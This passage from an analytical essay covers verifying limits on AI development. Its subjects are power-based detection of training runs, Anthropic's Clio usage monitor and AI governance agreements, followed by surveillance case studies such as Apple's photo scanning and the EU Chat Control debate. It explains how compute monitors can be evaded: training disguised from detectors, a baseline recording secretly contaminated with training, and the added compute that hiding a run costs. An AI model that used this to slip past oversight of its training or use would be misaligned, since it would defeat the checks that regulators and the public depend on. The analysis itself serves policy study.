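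A cruder option is to limit how fast data can move between chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that this would stop a buyer from connecting many chips into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. Countries could then export such chips more freely. The limit wouldn't reveal how buyers use the chips, because nobody would need to monitor that use.

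### Detecting training from electricity use

In 2026, researchers tested whether electrical measurements can show that a chip is training a model. When many chips train a model together, about once a second they all calculate, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. Answering users' requests, called inference, has no such steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

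*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two earlier studies that year in which software learned to recognise AI training. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 per cent accuracy with a probe that measured the current going into a chip. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent with readings from the chips themselves, across nine types of chip. But in the second study, detection fell to 43 per cent when the operator disguised the training in a way the software hadn't learned to recognise.

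Kimpson tried to avoid this problem by teaching a monitor only what permitted work looks like, so that it flags anything else. He clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within periods of permitted work. The monitor caught all of them, typically three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work.

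This result is impressive, but the test was very small. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, tiny by current standards, and didn't test the monitor against an operator who had studied it and adjusted their methods. The method also depends on an initial clean recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, so the problem is obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and later miss it without any warning.

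Inspectors can look for this fault by testing the monitor on work they know is training. One faulty version flagged only 0.17 per cent of it, while a working version flagged all of it. Kimpson found that this test doesn't catch every contaminated recording, so inspectors would also need to control what the chip does during the recording.

Fitting a probe to every chip would be a huge job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead studies a single meter that an inspector could clamp around the cable supplying a whole building and then seal. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. The frequency of the training signal drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so a detector tuned to one fixed frequency soon loses it. The paper uses a method from sonar that tracks a signal as its frequency changes.

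| Simulated test | Result |
|---|---|
| Operator makes no attempt to hide | At least 96% of runs detected, with 1% false alarms |
| Best attempt to hide, over five minutes | Up to 73% of observations miss the training |
| Best attempt to hide, over a day | At least 87% of runs detected, with 0.1% false alarms |
| Extra compute needed for the best attempt to hide | 93% to 267% |

The last row may matter most. A run that would normally take $100 million of computing would cost between $193 million and $367 million if hidden. By the formula for deterring cheats, an 87 per cent chance of detection is enough if the operator would gain less than about 6.7 times the penalty by cheating. That margin is comfortable for an ordinary commercial advantage, but not for a technology that could make its owner too powerful to punish.

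However, Kimpson and colleagues did not test their detector at a real data centre. They used power readings from a mathematical model and had to choose many of the figures for inference themselves. They measured the cost of hiding only on small training runs, so it could be quite different for large ones. Other computing work with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector. A trial at a working data centre would be the obvious next step.

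### Monitoring how people use AI

An agreement might also cover how people use AI systems after training, but a power meter can't distinguish a cooking question from a request for help with a weapon. Distinguishing them requires reading the conversations, which can contain people's medical worries and business plans.

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use its Claude models without having its staff read their conversations. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain, it works in four main steps:

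1. An AI model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers and discards any group that comes from too few conversations or accounts.
3. Another model writes a title and a short summary of each group.
4. A model checks the summaries and removes any that contain private information.

Analysts see only the summaries and statistics that remain. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Tamkin and colleagues tested how well the tool sorts conversations and how much private information remains in its output.

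| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Sorting 19,476 invented conversations by topic | 94% correct, against 5% for guessing |
| Sorting 19,488 invented conversations on harmful topics | 84% correct |
| Private information in 5,000 real conversations | about 10% of them |
| Private information after the first step | about 1.5% |
| Private information in the group summaries | none found |
| Accuracy of the automated privacy checker | 98% of 1,237 test cases |

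The "none found" result is only as reliable as the checker, which is itself an AI model. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees are hard to apply to summaries written in ordinary language, so Clio relies on several imperfect safeguards instead. In Nielsen's terms, Clio's limits are partly built into its design, but nobody has proved that they hold.

Anthropic can also relax Clio's privacy limits. When it looks for abuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Used this way, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, though no single conversation looked suspicious. But the version that protects privacy best can't identify offenders, so identifying them means relying on rules about which employees may view the results.

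Clio is also poorly suited to looking for a recipe for ruin. It finds patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it would not be useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If one person could cause a catastrophe, a monitor would most need to catch that single case.

Provably beneficial surveillance may be more useful for letting outsiders check companies' claims about their products than for verifying limits on AI development. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR each used a tool now called Anthropic Insights to study about 250,000 conversations. The groups chose their own questions and could publish unflattering answers. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved work with serious consequences,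 although earlier research had suggested people mostly kept such work for themselves.

The researchers never saw a conversation, which protected users but made mistakes hard to notice. A badly worded question could sort conversations into misleading groups, and nobody outside Anthropic could check the groups against the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says that the company withheld one set of answers from the Oxford study for this reason. It also altered or removed a few other groups, mainly those that described how users had got round its safeguards. The data stayed on Anthropic's servers, so the researchers had to trust the company to draw a fair sample, and a regulator that suspected a company of hiding something would want stronger assurance.

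Before sharing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. They couldn't, though they linked one group to a popular piece of open-source software. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, dispute that the audit is conclusive. In tests on their own copy of Clio, they recovered private medical details from up to 65 per cent of the invented conversations they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical on the real system.

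### What companies and governments have agreed

No government had adopted a system like Shavit's by the autumn of 2026. The newest arrangements were mostly voluntary, and the binding ones relied heavily on developers' reports about themselves.

The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could learn things that sensors can't detect, such as whether managers ignored a worrying test result. But the promises are voluntary. Unless a law or contract provides otherwise, an embedded evaluator depends on the company that admits them, whereas the monitors in the successful villages Elinor Ostrom studied answered to everyone who shared the pasture or canal.

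On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026), but the appointment didn't make the accord enforceable.

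The United States and China took a smaller step when they agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Washington announced the agreement on 25 September, and the next exchange is due by November, Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A channel like this could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. It doesn't limit what either country may build, so inspectors would have nothing to verify.

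American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects some employees who report dangers, which gives legal backing to one of Baker and colleagues' six layers. The law doesn't require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*), and developers have to register from November 2026.

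The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has to notify the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A separate law delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), but it didn't suspend the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

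The EU's threshold matches the one Shavit used in his estimate of 232 inspectors, but the Commission has neither those inspectors nor chips that log their own activity. It relies mainly on developers to report how much compute they used. It can investigate a figure that looks wrong, but it would have little to examine if a developer never reported a model.

### Cheaper training and longer thinking

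Limits on compute become weaker as researchers learn to train models more efficiently. Suppose the compute needed to reach a certain level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After four years, it is 1/81 of what it was. To keep catching training runs that reach that level, Shavit's inspectors would have to carry out 81 times as many chip inspections, or almost 19 million a year. He assumed 10 million chips would exist, so they would have to inspect each one about twice a year.

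Shavit answers that society may be most concerned about the most advanced models, which will probably still need a great deal of compute. This is reasonable if the danger comes from being first to a new ability, but less reassuring if a fixed level of ability is dangerous, because more and more people will be able to reach that level. In that case, monitoring compute gives society time to prepare defences but can't keep the ability out of reach for ever.

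Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run, by letting it use more computing time on each problem. A treaty that limited only training would not cover this, and a meter that detects training by its pattern of computing would record it as permitted work. The distinction between training a model and running it is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, so much of the computing in a training run is used to produce answers.

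Baker and colleagues' scheme covers large-scale use of models as well as training, and Shavit suggests that chips could log the weights of a model in use in much the same way. Both would help with services that run on thousands of chips, but neither would help much once someone had copied a model's weights, because many models can run on just a few ordinary graphics cards.

### Hidden data centres

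Inspectors can check only the chips they know about. If a worldwide register of 10 million chips missed 1 per cent, 100,000 would be unaccounted for. Based on Shavit's figure for the H100, those chips could do 10²⁵ calculations in just over a day and 10²⁷ in about four months if they ran at full efficiency. Real clusters are slower, but a register would still have to be extremely accurate to support a strict limit.

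A secret cluster of that size would be difficult to run. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts, and the owner would also have to hide the cooling equipment and trust the staff to keep quiet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes monitoring every relevant chip factory and registering all powerful AI chips with an international body. It predicts that intelligence agencies, with help from AI, would find anyone stockpiling other chips before they did real harm. That may be true of a company, but a treaty between rivals also has to deal with large countries, which would be much harder to catch if they controlled their own chip factories, power stations and police.

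Splitting the chips among many small sites would make each site harder to notice, but it would also slow training because the chips would have to exchange data over longer distances. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for large, scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres.

### Who controls the chips

A system that can verify a treaty can also help one government control others. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries. If its companies can also check where each chip is, it can enforce those restrictions much more effectively, whether or not the other countries have agreed to anything.

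Remote control of chips would add far more power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes chips that would slow down or stop working unless they kept receiving approval, and likens this to "distributing a veto". It presents the design as a way to make stolen or smuggled chips useless. But a hospital or a newspaper might depend on the same chips, and a government that held the veto could threaten to shut the chips down during an unrelated dispute.

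Baker and colleagues accept that verification could concentrate power and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. For example, designers could use threshold secret sharing to keep a chip working unless four of five countries agreed to stop it, so no government acting alone could use the shutdown as a weapon. This protects the chip's owner only if the five countries are not close allies, and the countries that make the chips would probably have the most say in choosing the five.

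Limiting what the system covers is a simpler protection. Shavit excludes personal computers because enforcing rules on them would mean policing what individuals do at home, which he considers ethically unacceptable. A power meter outside a data centre is also less threatening than a chip that accepts commands, since the meter can reveal something about the work inside but can't stop it. If training came to need less computing power and dangerous work moved onto smaller machines, governments would face pressure to lower the threshold, and monitoring would begin to cover people the original design excluded.

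## False alarms, blind spots and misuse of monitoring systems

A monitoring system that covers more people also flags more innocent ones. This happens even if the hardware is sound, nobody steals a key and the software works exactly as promised, because the people it is meant to find are so rare.

### Eight million false alarms

Suppose one person in ten million is preparing a catastrophe, and a test catches 99.9 per cent of these people but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. In a population of eight billion, the test would catch about 799 of the 800 dangerous people. It would also flag about eight million innocent people, so only about one in 10,000 of those flagged would be dangerous.

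The general formula is

share of flagged people who are dangerous = *sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of the population that is dangerous (the base rate), *s* is the share of dangerous people the test catches, and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags. When *b* is this small, a better catch rate hardly helps. Raising *s* to 100 per cent would add about one person to the 799. For half of the flagged people to be dangerous, *f* would have to fall to about one in ten million, which is 10,000 times lower than in the example.

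If each investigation takes ten hours, the eight million false alarms from a single round of testing would keep about 45,000 investigators busy for a year. If the test ran every day and its mistakes were random, about 31 per cent of innocent people would come under suspicion at least once a year.

Further tests can reduce false alarms. If everyone flagged by the first test took a second and then a third, each as accurate as the first, only about eight innocent people would fail all three, and the tests would still catch about 798 of the 800. But this assumes that the tests' errors are unrelated. An innocent virologist who orders unusual DNA, reads about past pandemics and works alone at night might fail all three.

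There is also a 55 per cent chance that the first test misses at least one of the 800.

### Monitoring a critical supply

A flagged person is more likely to be dangerous if the monitor covers only something that a dangerous person would need. Suppose 100,000 people use a critical supply, such as a material that every weapon of a certain kind requires. The same test wrongly flags about 100 of them, few enough for investigators to look into each case properly. If one user is dangerous, about one in 100 flagged people is dangerous, instead of one in 10,000. People who don't use the supply keep their privacy.

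*on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends considering this kind of control before universal surveillance, and says it seems to have worked fairly well for nuclear materials. The essay also suggests screening people with access to dangerous materials or information, as intelligence agencies screen applicants, though it claims no great confidence in its argument.

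A narrow monitor can't catch anyone who finds another route. If 200 of the 800 dangerous people could do without the supply, even a perfect test of its users would miss all 200. More people would look for other routes once they knew about the test, just as a buyer of dangerous DNA can look for a provider that doesn't screen. Each expansion of the monitor to cover another route would bring in more innocent people and more false alarms.

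A narrow monitor also requires someone to know in advance which supplies are critical. In 1935, few governments would have thought to track uranium.

### Seeing an activity without understanding it

The calculations so far depend on knowing the test's catch rate, but nobody can measure that rate for a kind of attack that nobody has tried or imagined. Nielsen describes the underlying difficulty as recognising danger, since a monitor may observe an activity clearly without understanding what it is for.

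Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century military leader learning about the Manhattan Project in 1945. The project's secrecy and size would suggest that it was important, but someone who knew only nineteenth-century physics couldn't have worked out why anybody would process so much uranium. He also gives a real example from the Second World War, when the German High Command knew about Britain's radar stations but put too little effort into destroying them because it didn't appreciate how much the country's air defence depended on them.

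Methods that protect privacy can make this problem worse. A human guard who watches everything in a laboratory might notice something odd that no rule mentions. A system that reveals only whether a freezer opened after midnight can't do that, because its designers had to decide beforehand what counts as suspicious. They could add an alarm for anything unusual, but innocent people often behave unusually, so this would cause more false alarms.

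Nielsen therefore thinks that DNA screening, and safety more generally, is best understood as a social process in which defence and attack evolve together. The quality of the screening algorithm matters less than whether defenders understand more than attackers, and whether society can keep it that way. Suppose attackers find a new way past a screening system once a year, and defenders take three months to notice it and fix the software. The system is then open to attack for a quarter of the time. If better tools let attackers find a new way every three months, and defenders work no faster, the system is always open to attack.

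Defenders have the advantage that they can share what they learn openly, while attackers usually have to hide. Nielsen suggests that small and fairly harmless cases of misuse may also help by keeping screeners alert, much as a mild infection prepares the immune system for a worse one. This only helps with dangers that start small. Defenders have to attack their own systems to find weaknesses where the first successful attack would be a catastrophe.

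A system that seems to work can also make people careless. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that a society without surveillance has good reason to prepare for disasters, while one that trusts its surveillance may stop preparing and suffer more when a threat gets through. Vaccines, air filters and emergency plans are still worth paying for even if the monitoring system has never missed anything.

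### What Stasi informers did to trust

By the 1980s, about 1 per cent of East Germans were secret informers for the Stasi, keeping their ordinary jobs while reporting on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Some areas had many more informers than others. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) used these differences to estimate how the surveillance affected society after Germany reunified in 1990.

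Simply comparing areas could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how heavily to spy, but the districts had hardly any other powers of their own, and the government had drawn their borders rather unsystematically in 1952. Lichter and colleagues also predicted the number of informers in each county from the average in the rest of its district, which removes the influence of anything peculiar to that county.

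The table shows the estimated effect of raising the density of informers by one standard deviation, which is more than a third of the average density.

| Outcome after reunification | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 of a standard deviation lower |
| Monthly income | €84 lower |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |

People in heavily spied-on counties were also more inclined to retaliate when wronged, less interested in politics and less likely to be self-employed. Trust fell before incomes did, and lower educational attainment explains much of the economic damage. Lichter and colleagues think people who trust others less also invest less in education. These results come from a working paper, but the version that Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* also finds a lasting loss of trust.

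The study compares heavier spying with lighter spying inside a dictatorship, so it can't show what would have happened with no spying. It is also about people who betrayed those close to them, so the results are more relevant to schemes that encourage people to report on their colleagues than to a power meter outside a data centre.

### Chilling effects after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much internet and telephone data the agency collected. Researchers then looked for signs that the revelations had led people to change their lawful behaviour for fear of surveillance, which is called a chilling effect.

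The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that monthly views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles dropped by about 30 per cent after the disclosures. Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in 11 countries for 282 terms, which people had rated by how likely each was to get someone into trouble. Searches fell for the terms rated likely to cause trouble with the American government.

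Neither study followed individual readers, so neither can rule out that some people kept reading about the same subjects through services that hid their identity. Interest in terrorism may also have been unusually high just before the disclosures because of the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, which would make the later drop look larger. The studies are good evidence that many people changed what they looked up under their own names, but they can't show how much knowledge or debate was lost.

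An experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, published in 2016, avoids some of these problems. She reminded some participants that the government might be monitoring what they did online, then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes against the Islamic State group. The reminder discouraged those who considered the surveillance justified from expressing an opinion they thought was unpopular, but it didn't have this effect on participants in general.

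If this result holds more widely, convincing the public that a system is justified might make its supporters more cautious about disagreeing with the majority. That would be a problem for provably beneficial surveillance, which people would have good reason to accept. However, the result comes from a single experiment about one invented post, and the experiment measured what people said they would do.

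### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021, Apple announced a system that would use several of the best privacy methods at once. It was meant to find people who stored known images of child sexual abuse on iCloud, Apple's online storage service, without letting Apple look through anyone else's photographs. It would have worked roughly as follows:

1. Child-safety organisations would supply codes for images they had already identified. Apple would use only codes that came from at least two organisations under different governments.
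2. Before uploading a photograph, an iPhone would calculate a code for it. Similar pictures would get the same code, so cropping or resizing an image wouldn't hide it.
3. The phone would compare this code with a scrambled copy of the list, using private set intersection, and attach the encrypted result to the photograph. The phone itself wouldn't learn whether there was a match.
4. Apple could decrypt the matching results only when an account had about 30 of them, because each match supplied one share of the key.
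5. An employee would then check the images before Apple reported the account.

Apple's threshold of 30 matches addressed the base-rate problem. Suppose an innocent person has 10,000 photographs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of matching by accident. The chance of two or more accidental matches is about one in 20,000, and the chance of 30 is negligible. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

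That figure covers accidents but not deliberate attacks. Within about two weeks, outsiders had extracted the matching software from iPhones and produced two different pictures with the same code. Apple replied that this wasn't the final version and that a second, secret check on its servers would catch such pictures. The discovery still showed that the code was easier to fool than an estimate based on ordinary photographs suggested. Innocent people would not necessarily have been reported to the police, because the employee's review would have been a further protection.

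The more serious criticism was that the system could search for other material. In October 2021, fourteen security researchers, including the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, published the paper "Bugs in Our Pockets". They argued that scanning on a user's own device makes everything on it potentially open to search, while earlier scanning covered only what people had chosen to share. A government could demand that the secret list include other images, such as political cartoons, or that the phone check every photograph and not just those it was about to upload. Criminals could avoid the system by altering their images or using another service.

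Apple's plan included partial safeguards. A government would have had to get a code past organisations in two jurisdictions, and users could have checked that their phones had the same list as everyone else's. Apple also promised to refuse any demand to scan for other material, but that promise has limited value if a law compels the company to comply. In February 2025, after reports of a secret British order for access to encrypted data, Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new users in Britain, though it didn't build the access the government reportedly wanted.

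Apple postponed the scanning plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later told a child-safety group that such scanning could give data thieves new targets and lead to demands for mass surveillance, which was much the same argument its critics had made. The decision also made known images of abuse on iCloud less likely to be found. The plan failed mainly because too few people trusted the system's limits to stay in place, rather than because of its cryptography.

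### The European dispute over message scanning

The European Union has been debating a broader form of scanning since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law that critics call Chat Control. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the law would let authorities order a messaging service to scan what its users send, for up to 24 months to find abuse images and up to 12 months to find grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. The orders could apply to services with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Such a service would have to scan messages on the user's own phone.

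The part of the proposal that covers encrypted messages has lost most of its support. The European Parliament excluded these messages in 2023, and by September 2026 the national governments in the Council of the EU had also rejected scanning them on people's phones, according to the German report *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. The remaining dispute is mostly about messages that companies can already read. Parliament wants to limit scanning to particular suspects and require a judge's approval, while many governments want companies to be free to scan everyone.

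The argument for scanning everyone is that police can't identify most offenders in advance, so companies that scanned only existing suspects would miss them. Some governments also fear that fewer images would be found. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-safety organisation, told TechRadar in *Chat Control* that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the problem.

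The base-rate argument is strongest against scanning for material that nobody has identified before. In an open letter on 1 December 2026, about 600 scientists from 34 countries wrote that no reliable system can find new abuse images or grooming with error rates below a few per cent. Suppose a service carries 100 million pictures a day, 1,000 of them illegal, and its software wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. Even if the software catches all 1,000, it flags about two million innocent pictures a day, many of which may be family photographs or intimate pictures that teenagers took of themselves.

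Matching known images is much more accurate, but the scientists have also become more critical of it, citing studies that show common matching methods are easy to evade. F-News' *EU-Chatkontrolle* reports their warning that deliberate attacks could cause hundreds of thousands of users to be falsely accused. The Internet Watch Foundation's technology chief had earlier dismissed such objections as misconceptions about how detection works.

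EU governments don't agree among themselves either. Root.cz's *Chat Control* reports that France and Hungary want scanning to cover grooming, while Italy, the Netherlands and several others would allow it only for known images. Poland would limit scanning to suspects. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that when talks stalled in November, the governments apparently considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators. At the beginning of December the governments and Parliament still disagreed, and officials hoped the round due on 8 December would be the last.

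### Function creep and the checks against it

Function creep is the use of a monitoring system for purposes other than the one that justified it. It can happen without bad intent, because each new use can look sensible by itself. Once a government has paid for a system to prevent catastrophes, using it against burglars as well costs little and does some good. European governments required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers largely to fight terrorism and serious crime. The EU's highest court has repeatedly ruled against keeping everyone's traffic and location data. But in 2024 it let French authorities use stored internet addresses, under certain conditions, to identify people suspected of illegal file-sharing.

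A law that restricts monitoring data to one purpose can hold even under pressure to make an exception. Germany's motorway toll system for lorries records where vehicles travel, and the law allowed the operator to use the data only for tolls. When a lorry driver spent several years shooting at other vehicles on the motorways, the police couldn't get the toll data, so they set up their own number-plate readers and caught him in 2013.

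Singapore instead relied on a promise from ministers that its COVID-19 app would be used only to trace contacts. In January 2021, ministers told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. After complaints, parliament passed a law limiting police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime, which gave people more protection than before but less than ministers had promised.

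Splitting control of the data works only if the key holders are willing to refuse requests. Luca, a German app that recorded visits to restaurants during the pandemic, encrypted the record of each visit so that nobody could read it unless the restaurant and the local health office both cooperated. In November 2021 a man in Mainz died in a fall after leaving a restaurant, and the police wanted to find witnesses. The health office asked the restaurant for the data as if there had been an infection, and the police obtained the details of 21 guests. Prosecutors later admitted that this had no adequate legal basis. The encryption had worked, but neither key holder had a strong reason to question the request.

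Germany's official contact-tracing app avoided this weakness by keeping records of contacts on people's own phones, so the police had no central collection to request. When a monitoring system can work without collecting data in one place, leaving the data on separate devices is a stronger protection than splitting the key.

An expiry date forces supporters of a system to make their case again. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed a law that the NSA later used to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The relevant section had an expiry date, but this achieved little at first because Congress renewed the section several times while the public didn't know about the programme. When it next came up for renewal, in 2015, Snowden had revealed the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

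In 2021 the EU temporarily allowed companies to scan messages for child sexual abuse images despite its privacy rules, and in 2024 it extended the permission by two years. Parliament refused a further extension in March 2026 by 307 votes to 306, so the permission expired on 3 April. In July members voted 311 to 228 against reviving it, but at that stage rejecting the proposal required a majority of all members, or 361 votes. EU governments approved the new permission later that month.

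The revived permission lasts until April 2028. The Brussels Times reports in *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection* that it excludes services with end-to-end encryption, which was Parliament's condition. Parliament could set this limit on the scanning because the earlier permission had an expiry date. But the expiry date didn't keep the measure temporary, and the Irish government, which chaired the Council in late 2026, proposed making a version of it permanent.

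Audits can show whether a system is useful as well as whether anyone has abused it. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American agency, reported that it had found no case in which the phone-records programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. This finding helped the programme's opponents win the argument in Congress. Outside critics could not have settled the question themselves, because doing so required access to secret records.

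Internal audits offer limited reassurance that surveillance systems aren't being abused. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general listed 12 cases from the previous decade in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems, several of them to spy on partners or former partners. Some cases were discovered only because the employees confessed, sometimes during lie-detector tests. A low number of known abuses may therefore mean that abuse is rare or that auditors seldom find it. Automatic logs that employees can't alter would help to show which is true, provided that somebody outside the agency reads them.

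Even an independent auditor needs protection from the government it examines. In January 2025, Donald Trump removed the oversight board's three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to carry out much of its work. The main public check on several surveillance programmes had largely stopped working, although nobody had broken any code and no court had ruled against the board.
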